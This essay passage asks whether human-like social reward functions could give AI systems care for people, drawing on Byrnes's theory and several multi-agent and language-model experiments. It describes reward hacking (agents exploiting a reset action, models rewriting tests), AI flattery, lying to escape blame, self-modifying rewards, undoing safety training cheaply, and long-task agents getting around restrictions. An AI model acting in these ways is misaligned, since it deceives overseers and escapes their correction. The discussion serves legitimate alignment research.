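Evolution worked under severe limits, however. As Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, what most animals learn is lost when they die, so only changes to the genome reach the next generation. Designers have several advantages:

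- They can save a trained system, copy it and continue from any point.
- They can look inside the learner for signs of deception, while selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves.
- They can change the reward directly in the middle of training, instead of waiting for a mutation.
- They can start with a system that already has human concepts.

The last of these could make the grounding problem much easier. Unlike a genome, engineers can train a network first, look for the part that represents friends, and then connect it to a reward.

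Byrnes uses a partly invented example to show how far prior learning can narrow a search. A language model with random connections might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of solving a difficult math problem. After learning to predict human text, it might succeed 0.1% of the time, and after further training, 30% of the time. Learning from text would reduce the search from about 166 bits to about 10, and the further training would reduce it to about 2.

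Text might narrow the search for motives in the same way. Byrnes agrees that language models can pick up fairly kind behaviour by imitating people, though he expects the benefit to shrink as training relies more on reinforcement learning. He thinks people learn differently, because they copy others only when they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. Learning what other people do, or even what they feel, does not by itself create a wish to help them.

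Pope thinks brains and language models are more alike than Byrnes does, because both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement directing that learning. If Pope is right, designers can learn more about their existing systems from human development. If Byrnes is right, a language model's kindness is a separate reason for optimism, but it is little evidence about whether a reward function could produce kindness from scratch.

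Attaching a reward to a learned concept is also risky, because a system may earn the reward by exploiting errors in the concept. A language model trained too hard to score well with a learned judge produces strange outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly, such as one word repeated over and over. This gibberish is harmless, but Byrnes expects a capable planner to find harmful errors. A network's concept of a happy friend may work in ordinary cases but fail when a powerful system looks for the easiest way to trigger it.

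### What the human specification takes for granted

The genetic specification of social motives is short only because a human body, a childhood and a society supply the rest. An AI system may lack some of these:

| Condition | What it gives people | What an AI system has |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Pain, warmth and arousal, which help a child learn what feelings are | Usually no equivalent, though designers could simulate parts of it |
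| A long childhood | Years of care and correction while the child is weak | Often a great deal of training, but no lasting bond with a carer |
| Peers of similar power | People who can refuse, retaliate or leave | Possibly no equals, if it becomes much more capable than people |
| A culture | Local rules about sharing, honesty and respect | A vast amount of text for language models, about rules that people made for one another |

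The body matters especially in Byrnes's theory, because the thought assessor that registers another person's stress must first learn from one's own arousal. A machine with no arousal would lack that training signal, so its designers would have to invent a substitute or find a different circuit.

Suppose *A* is an AI system with its usual training, *M* is the social motive, and *S* is a set of substitutes for whatever the system lacks. Apart from a small correction,

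K(*M* | *A*) ≤ K(*S* | *A*) + K(*M* | *A*, *S*)

If the reward rules took 50 kilobytes and a simulated body and family took 5 megabytes, the total would be about 5.05 megabytes, which is still small for software. The greater problem is that designers would have to find and check each substitute as well as the rules.

Some of the conditions may be unnecessary. People born blind, for example, never see a smile but become no less moral than others. Designers might also find a shorter route that works only in machines. But neither possibility follows from the size of the human specification.

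Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which he says took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Readers replied that the person has already spent years learning to see and move, and often watching other people drive. Over more than a century, people have also redesigned cars, signs and road rules to suit human drivers. A week of lessons is enough because of this earlier learning and design.

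Similar power among people may be the hardest condition to replace. People often have selfish reasons to cooperate, because others can punish them or stop helping. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems. Laws and institutions could be extended to AI, but Byrnes warns against assuming that a system that cooperates in the 95% of cases where it benefits will also cooperate in the other 5%.

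### People often treat outsiders badly

Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there. Byrnes points out that killing or enslaving them and taking their property was even more profitable, and that Europeans broke treaties with people who had helped them. Most of these Europeans presumably had normal social motives, but those motives did not reliably protect strangers who had less power. Humans will be in the same position as those strangers if AI systems become much more capable than humans.

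However, Byrnes also points out that working adults don't want to take everything from their retired parents and get rid of their pets, even though they could if they joined together. Marblestone mentions that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton takes hope from the maternal instinct, because it lets a baby strongly influence a more intelligent and powerful adult. Parents are probably the best human example of caring for someone much less powerful. But they usually give this care to a few particular children, and Harlow's motherless monkeys show that parents can fail to care even for those.

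A designer could try to improve on people by leaving out spite, or by making the system treat everyone as a friend. This is a sensible aim, and nothing in Byrnes's theory rules it out. But each change makes the system's rewards less like human ones. We know of no person with the modified rewards, so we can't infer from human kindness that they would work.

A process that gives good results in 95% of people may not be reliable enough for AI. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives. In a city of a million, nearly 50,000 people could lack these drives, but the others can restrain them. Copies of one AI system would probably all have the same flaw, so there would be no majority of better copies to restrain them.

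### Drives can misfire in new surroundings

Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, but the plants they eat grow when the weather is warm enough. As the climate changes, the animals arrive at the wrong time. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* compares this to human appetites for rich food or social approval, which evolved long before processed sugar and social media. In each case the drive still works as it did before but no longer brings the benefit for which it evolved.

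Designers can update a reward function much faster than evolution can change a drive, but this helps only if they notice the problem and the system lets them fix it. A very capable AI might change its own surroundings faster than designers could respond, for instance by inventing new technology.

Learned values can also correct a misfiring drive. Many people refuse an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own rewards. This is admirable in people, but it should concern a designer, because an AI could also act against the rewards it was given, or change them, to protect something it had come to value.

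### Evolution did not produce people who seek fitness

Genes spread when their carriers leave more descendants, yet few people try to leave as many as possible, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky compares AI training to evolution to argue that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. *IABIED Book Review* summarises his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book uses humans as an existence proof of how powerful intelligence can be, and argues that a superintelligence would have strange values by default.

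Byrnes replies that evolution first shaped innate rewards, which then shaped what each person wanted. He says AI designers will probably need only the second step, because they can write the rewards themselves. He still considers that step dangerous, because nobody knows which rewards to write.

Pope rejects the analogy more completely. He argues that evolution could influence what people learned only indirectly, through the genome, while AI training changes the learner itself. His essay is mainly about whether AI abilities will suddenly outrun human values, as human abilities seemed to outrun evolution, but this argument applies here too.

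These replies weaken the analogy considerably. A closer comparison is between the rewards a person receives and what that person comes to want, which match better. People whose friends make them happy usually come to care about those friends. The match is still imperfect, as people show when they refuse addictive drugs.

A more serious problem for the optimistic argument is that nobody chose compassion as a goal before selection produced it. People found some compassion in the result and approved of it afterward. The human case shows that some short set of rewards leads to some kind of caring. Designers have the harder task of choosing the kind of caring in advance and then finding rewards that produce it.

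### Whether AI objectives are too simple

Chen and Macosko argue that AI developers have copied the part of the brain that scales up easily and neglected the part that provides its goals. Training on human ratings usually comes late, after a model has learned most of what it knows. Evolution instead produced many opposing drives that check one another. Chen and Macosko therefore suggest that alignment may be a problem of "architectural under-specification", meaning that AI systems lack the rich objectives that brains have.

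Whether a genetic specification counts as short or simple depends on the comparison. Even 45 kilobytes is far shorter than a list of the brain's connections, but far longer than a reward function that gives +1 for winning a game. If human social motives need thousands of specialised rules, a designer who writes one line about human happiness has probably left out something important.

But complexity alone does not make a reward function good. Most of the varied cell types in the steering subsystem may have nothing to do with other people, and a long list of drives for food, sleep and safety would not make an AI kind. A reward model trained on human ratings can also be very large, since it is often a neural network itself, so its flaws cannot be due to a lack of bits. Byrnes similarly objects to systems that adjust the mixture of many reward signals, because having more mixtures to choose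 from does not help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour.

Steven Byrnes expects the right solution to reward design to look more like readable code than a huge trained model that judges behavior. *Foom & Doom 2* estimates that the part of the human reward function that produces compassion and norm-following is equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of code. At 40 bytes a line, 500 lines would take up 20 kilobytes, not counting the detectors.

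Wei Dai, commenting on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, suspects that evolution, over a long time, may have changed brain wiring and learning rules in many ways to prevent the most harmful kinds of reward hacking, where an agent gets the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The result could be a "mishmash" that only partly solves the problem and gives designers little guidance. Byrnes replied with a simpler model, in which the reward function adds up terms for things like food, pain and social approval. The cell atlases cannot settle this disagreement, because they count cell types without showing what each one is for.

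### How far the existence proof goes

The human case is strong evidence against the claim that no reward function could make an intelligent learner care about others. Researchers could also narrow the search for such a function by working out the circuits for compassion in people or other mammals. This would let them rule out a great many candidates, and each bit of correct information would halve the expected length of a blind search.

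A short genetic specification of human social motives is weak evidence that the same rewards would work in a machine without a body, a childhood or equals. It is almost no evidence that designers will find suitable rewards soon, because finding a short description could take as many attempts as there are possible descriptions. It also gives little help in checking a machine's motives, because people have never had to verify the motives of something far more capable than themselves.

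Byrnes accepts both the existence proof and these limits. He thinks a solution probably exists and has spent years looking for one. But in his 2025 essay he wrote that nobody had a plan that gave strong reason to expect safety, and that people should stay open to the possibility that no practical plan exists. He also thinks companies could make a lot of money from powerful reinforcement learning systems without solving the problem, so commercial success would not show that they had found the right reward function.

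## Social rewards tried in artificial agents

Steve Byrnes has made the most developed proposal for giving an AI social rewards modelled on human ones. He starts from his proposed brain circuit for compassion and spite, and asks which parts of it a designer should copy. Other researchers have built agents that gain or lose reward depending on what happens to other agents. These agents are far simpler than anything Byrnes has in mind, but they show which social rewards change behaviour and how such rewards can fail.

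### Sympathy reward and approval reward

*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the brain treats another person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about oneself at the time:

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings while thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval reward: wanting them to like or admire one |
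| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight |

"Friend" here includes anyone a person likes or looks up to. Sympathy reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Approval reward is the same reaction when the friend's feeling comes with a thought about the person, as when a friend is delighted by a gift the person chose.

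A belief is enough to trigger either reward. Someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels good at that moment, although nothing around them has changed. Byrnes thinks this is possible because thought assessors feed into the reward. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could close their eyes and feel better, and would learn to ignore any spider they couldn't see.

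Sympathy reward should lead people to help their friends, and Byrnes thinks it also makes principles such as "prevent suffering" seem right. Approval reward should make people seek credit and prestige, avoid blame, and follow the norms of those they admire, as when 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. People can also get a little approval reward by imagining how they look to others, and Byrnes would not be surprised if some do this 10,000 times a day. He thinks this habit produces pride and a lasting self-image.

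### The failures Byrnes expects

Sympathy reward makes it unpleasant to watch a friend suffer, but helping is only one way to stop that feeling. A person can also look away, decide that the sufferer is really fine, or see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant or less than a person. Byrnes uses this to explain dehumanisation and indifference to slaves. He finds it harder to explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend, and suggests that approval reward is part of the reason, because people like to imagine that others see them as compassionate.

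Things that feel nothing, such as teddy bears, can also trigger the reward. Byrnes counts the engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts to help LaMDA, a Google language model, as another example.

A powerful AI with only sympathy reward might decide to maximise pleasure. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of an AI that straps everyone to tables and puts them on heroin drips. Approval reward should discourage this, because people would object. But approval reward has its own dangers, including flattery, lying to escape blame, and caring about arbitrary things because one's friends do. An AI that wanted admiration above all could also brainwash people into adoring it.

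Approval reward may also depend on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, but a far more capable AI could often be certain that nobody would find out. He responds that he would dislike being caught in a lie even if the other person didn't mind, and that he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters more to him than fear of exposure, and that such pride could survive an AI's large advantage in power over people if it developed in the right way. His evidence is his own introspection, and he has always lived among people who could catch him.

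Byrnes describes two ways in which such pride could develop. A man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first way for an AI, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather reward the AI for resolving its own confusion, hoping it will come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He admits that this looks like "a crazy and convoluted solution".

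He would also leave out the two rewards that concern enemies. But the circuit detects other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, so an AI that lacked a major human emotion might misread people. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

Byrnes argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy reward should be useful without overwhelming the AI's other motives, because a very strong reward would make the AI force bliss on people and a very weak one would do nothing. That does not follow, because a moderate reward could be too weak to protect people and still strong enough to do harm. Byrnes agrees that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right strength.

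He designed the proposal for a future AI that learns as a brain does, so nobody can test all of it yet.

### Guilt and envy in groups of agents

In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg described an evolution-inspired way to search for reward functions. The designer chooses a measure of success, tries many reward functions, and keeps the one whose agents succeed most across a range of environments. The chosen reward can differ from the measure of success, just as an animal can enjoy sweet food without wanting descendants. Singh and his colleagues concluded that rewards for activities such as exploration differ only in degree from rewards for things such as food.

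At first, researchers mostly wrote social rewards by hand. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the economists' formula for disliking unequal shares to groups of five learning agents. In simplified form, each agent's reward was

apples eaten − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The shortfall and lead compare the agent's recent apples with those of each other agent. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has recently eaten 10 apples and the other four have eaten 6 each. Guilt reduces the leader's reward by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Each of the others is 4 apples behind the leader and level with the other three, so its average shortfall is 1 and envy reduces its reward by 5 × 1 = 5.

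The agents played two games in which selfish behavior benefits an agent at first but later hurts everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In either game, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

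Ordinary agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had a reward term for guilt, two of them regularly cleaned the water and the group did well. A term for envy did not help. In Harvest, a single agent with the envy term was enough to protect the apples, because it fined agents that took too many, but the group lost a huge amount to fines. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest.

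In a simpler test, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten ones to another agent. Selfish agents did not press the button, while guilty agents often did, although they could only lose apples by pressing it.

A short formula can therefore make agents share and restrain themselves, but Hughes and colleagues found that selfish agents could easily exploit those with a guilt signal, and that the signal worked only when most of the group had it. Delaying the signal in Cleanup also removed its benefit, so it seems to have worked partly by punishing agents long before the orchard failed.

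### Rewards evolved for the group

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used the same two games but let simulated evolution find the social reward. A neural network took the recent rewards of all five players and calculated a bonus or penalty for one of them. With five inputs and two hidden units, it had only 14 adjustable numbers. Agents learned quickly with this reward, which changed slowly through mutation and selection.

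The result depended on how the researchers selected the rewards. They first gave each agent its own reward network, mixed the agents at random, and kept the networks of the agents that earned the most. This individual selection mostly produced selfish rewards. The agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a social reward, whose total reward fell to zero, and only moderately better in Harvest.

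Agents learned to cooperate when they were grouped by how cooperatively they had recently behaved, so that cooperators met other cooperators. They also learned to cooperate when all five players had the same reward network, selected by the group's total. With a shared network, randomly mixed groups did as well as the sorted ones, and as well as agents with the handwritten guilt and envy terms.

The rewards differed between the two games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The network for Harvest had two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to stop others from taking too much. A reward that makes agents cooperate in one setting may therefore be wrong for another.

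These results favour designers over natural selection in one respect, because a designer can select rewards for their effect on a group. But the group's total was easy to measure because it was a count of apples. Wang and colleagues also gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, which removes the grounding problem. Smiles and frowns would be much noisier signals of reward, and agents could learn to fake them.

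### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man gave agents bodily needs and concluded that knowing about another agent's need was not enough to make an agent help. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), they extended the experiments to agents that move around and have to work out each other's needs.

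The basic version has an agent with food and a partner that cannot reach any. Each has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a 10% chance per step unless that agent eats. At every step the first agent eats or passes food to its partner. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. An agent's need is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and its reward is the amount by which its need falls. In the coupled version, the total need is

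own need + 0.5 × partner's need

Suppose the first agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing food lowers the partner's need by 2.94, and half of that, 1.47, counts as a gain for the first agent. Passing food also has a 10% chance of lowering the first agent's own energy, an expected loss of about 0.29. The first agent therefore gains on average by passing food, but without the coupling it would only risk a loss.

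Agents that could see their partner's energy but had no coupling hardly ever passed food. Even without seeing the partner's energy, agents with the coupling learned to pass food often, which kept both agents alive. Agents that had the coupling and could see the partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

In a harder version, each agent displayed its energy as an "expression" of five numbers, produced by a fixed network that was the same in both agents. The agent with food learned to decode its own expressions and then used this decoder on its partner's. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in a small world where the first agent had to fetch and carry the food:

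| What the agent with food had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

The results varied a lot between runs, and Yoshida and Man could not explain why even an untrained decoder helped so much.

This experiment comes closer to human empathy than the apple games do, because the agent uses its own states to learn what outward signs of need mean. Both Heyes and Byrnes think people learn something similar. The results also support separating understanding a feeling from wanting to relieve it, since understanding alone produced no help. But the agents always saw their own expressions, whereas a baby can't see its own face. Both agents also expressed need in exactly the same way, which an AI and a person would not. Finally, the agent with food could not look away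 from its partner, so the experiment could not show whether agents with this reward would look away instead of helping.

### Kinship and machine-written rewards

Two more recent approaches change where the social reward comes from. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives each agent a string of artificial genes and adds other agents' rewards to its own, weighted by the fraction of genes the two agents share. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 share three of four, so 75% of each agent's reward is added to the other's.

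A prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In one version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual betrayal gives each 1, and a lone betrayer gets 5 while the victim gets 0. The weighted reward makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 and betraying gives 5 + 0.75 × 0 = 5. Against a betrayer, cooperating gives 0 + 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 and betraying gives 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75.

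When agents share no genes, the weight is zero and betrayal is again the better choice. This is a poor model for an AI that should care about people, who are unlike it in most ways. Byrnes has warned that an AI could develop compassion for other AIs and none for humans, and a reward based on similarity would encourage that.

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), a language model writes a reward function as a program, agents train with it in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, and the model revises the program based on the results. The game's own reward comes so rarely that agents often learn nothing from it early in training. Programs from the second round of revision also rewarded intermediate steps, and agents trained with them learned faster and more steadily in four kitchens, including one where agents had otherwise failed.

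Automated search like this could make it much easier to try out rewards. However, the agents in a cooking game already share a goal, so the programs trained them to coordinate but gave them no reason to care about each other. The search also relied on a score that measured success correctly, and no such score exists for whether an AI cares about people.

### A reward in twelve numbers

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested how well a reward found by search works outside the conditions in which it was selected. Metoyer searched for rewards that help an agent solve puzzles with keys and doors in a simple grid world, and published the plan before the search began. The rewards are not social, but the study tests transfer and tampering more directly than the social experiments do.

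Each candidate reward is a "genome" of twelve numbers. It gives the agent four needs, for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief when the event happens, and a rate at which it refills. All needs start at 0.5, and at every step

drive = sum of (weight × need²)

reward = drive before − drive after

This reward is in addition to the reward for solving the puzzle. At 4 bytes per number, the genome takes up 48 bytes, not counting the code that detects the four events.

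In the genome that won the main search, the need for pickups has a weight of 0.632. The first pickup reduces this need from 0.5 to zero, which gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.158. The need never refills, so later pickups earn nothing. The same is true of dropping things and opening doors, and only the need for new views refills. In effect, the genome rewards the agent for trying each kind of action once and continuing to explore.

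Metoyer compared two searches of 120 candidates each. One drew genomes at random, and the other, called CMA-ES, moved towards those that had done well. Together with retests of the best candidates, the searches took 1,560 training runs on two puzzles. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each reward on both puzzles and on a third that the search had never used. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, with the number of agents that learned to solve the puzzle reliably in brackets:

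| Reward | Door and key | Locked room | New puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Best of random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Best of CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Handwritten needs | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The searched reward clearly transferred to the new puzzle, although only 4 of its 20 agents learned to solve it reliably. The handwritten reward did much better on that puzzle, where it counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door, and where its need to open the door kept refilling. Metoyer did not test which of these differences helped. On the locked-room puzzle, where the handwritten reward had to use general events, it did far worse than the searched reward.

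Random search did about as well as CMA-ES on the two original puzzles. Metoyer suggests that only four yes-or-no choices mattered much. If so, about one random genome in 16 would have all four right, and the search had to find only about 4 bits. Nobody knows whether good social rewards are anywhere near as easy to find.

### The shortcut

Metoyer then trained new agents with the winning genome on the door-and-key puzzle and gave them an action that set all their needs to zero. Pressing this reset at the start pays the whole drive at once:

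0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

That is the most the needs can pay in an episode, and an agent can collect it without touching the key.

The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the puzzle, compared with all 20 when the reset action did nothing. Agents with no added needs had a success rate of 0.286, so the reward that had helped was now worse than no added reward. The agents collected an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, almost the maximum. By the end of training they used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among the seven actions at random. Using it constantly would have gained them little, because most of the needs never refill. But using it early used up the rewards that would have led them to the key and the door.

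An earlier reward that Metoyer wrote by hand had failed in the same way, so the search gave no protection. It could not have selected against the shortcut, because the shortcut did not exist while the search ran. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, which is sensible but does not protect against unforeseen ones.

The reset resembles a person looking away from a suffering friend, since both remove the unpleasant signal but not its cause. An AI with a sympathy reward would have many more ways to do this than an agent in a grid world, such as avoiding information about people who are suffering or changing its own distress detector. The experiment covers only one puzzle and one reward, and the reset carried no penalty and was always available. Still, it shows that a reward can produce the intended behavior in a transfer test and fail to do so once there is an easier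 way to satisfy it.

### Language models start with the concepts

All these agents began training with no prior knowledge, so their designers had to supply the social signal. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, so it already has concepts of friends, promises and cruelty when developers begin to shape its behaviour.

Developers then train the model on examples of good answers. They also ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as a reward. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an untuned model more than 100 times its size. In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then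 judge pairs of answers by those principles to produce preference data. Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests.

Rewards based on people's preferences resemble approval reward and share some of its faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Byrnes would expect this flattery from an agent that learns to win approval by any means that works.

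### How little it takes to redirect a model

If a model already has a concept, training only has to select it. Selecting one of a million concepts takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, whereas building the concept from nothing could take far more. The description length K(*M* | *A*) can therefore be tiny when *A* is a model trained on many millions of mentions of kindness.

Several experiments suggest that a small change can go a long way:

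- In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with 65 billion adjustable numbers on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of cases.
- In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing it stopped most refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. This worked in 13 models.
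- In 2026 John Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on school mathematics problems to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes.

The last result concerns skill, not values, but its 13 numbers are almost as few as the 12 in Metoyer's genome. Those 13 numbers act on a language model that could already do most of the mathematics, whereas Metoyer's agents had to learn everything not in their genome from the start.

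Small changes can just as easily make a model worse. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training examples said that a teacher had asked for the flawed code. The training seems to have changed the model's general character, presumably because the model had already learned to link many kinds of bad behaviour from text about people who secretly do harm.

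A team that included Anna Soligo and Edward Turner then produced the same effect by adding about 19,000 numbers to a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers. At 2 bytes each, the added numbers take up 38 kilobytes. That is close to the 45 kilobytes estimated earlier for the wiring of human social motives, although the two figures measure different things. The added numbers do nothing without the model, which takes up about 28 gigabytes.

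A short specification of kindness is plausible for a language model, for the same reason that a few DNA changes can alter parental care in mice. But that doesn't mean developers can be sure which concept they have specified. An honest model and one whose goal is to seem honest would give the same answers to most training questions. A single bit of information might be enough to choose between them, but the training data would have to supply it by including questions the two would answer differently.

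### Do the lessons of innate drives apply?

Byrnes designed his social rewards for a system that learns mainly by reinforcement and keeps learning throughout its life. In such a system, a desire lasts only while rewards support it, so a person who stopped getting any reward from friends' happiness would eventually stop wanting them to be happy. This is why he thinks the reward function matters so much. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so values it acquired in training do not fade for lack of reward, and it may not need anything like an innate drive to maintain them.

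Developers could also attach a reward to a concept that a language model already has, as Byrnes suggests for concepts of human emotions. Researchers can find at least some such concepts and change behaviour by acting on them, as they have done with the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal.

Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on language models, especially to train them for long tasks. Byrnes warns that rewards can teach a system to avoid getting caught, and he thinks this applies fully to language models once most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. Metoyer's reset closely resembles what can happen in programming, where a model rewarded for passing tests can rewrite the tests. A model that learned kindness from text could then learn from its rewards when to ignore that kindness.

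The leading models of late 2026 have had both kinds of training, and their behaviour gives each side some support. In conversation they are usually considerate and refuse to help with serious harm, so heavy reinforcement learning has not erased what they learned from text and preferences. When working alone on long tasks, they sometimes get around a restriction to finish, as one would expect from rewards for finishing. The lessons from innate drives therefore seem to apply most to the part of training that rewards results. How far they apply to a whole model depends on how much of its motivation comes from that part, which nobody can yet measure.
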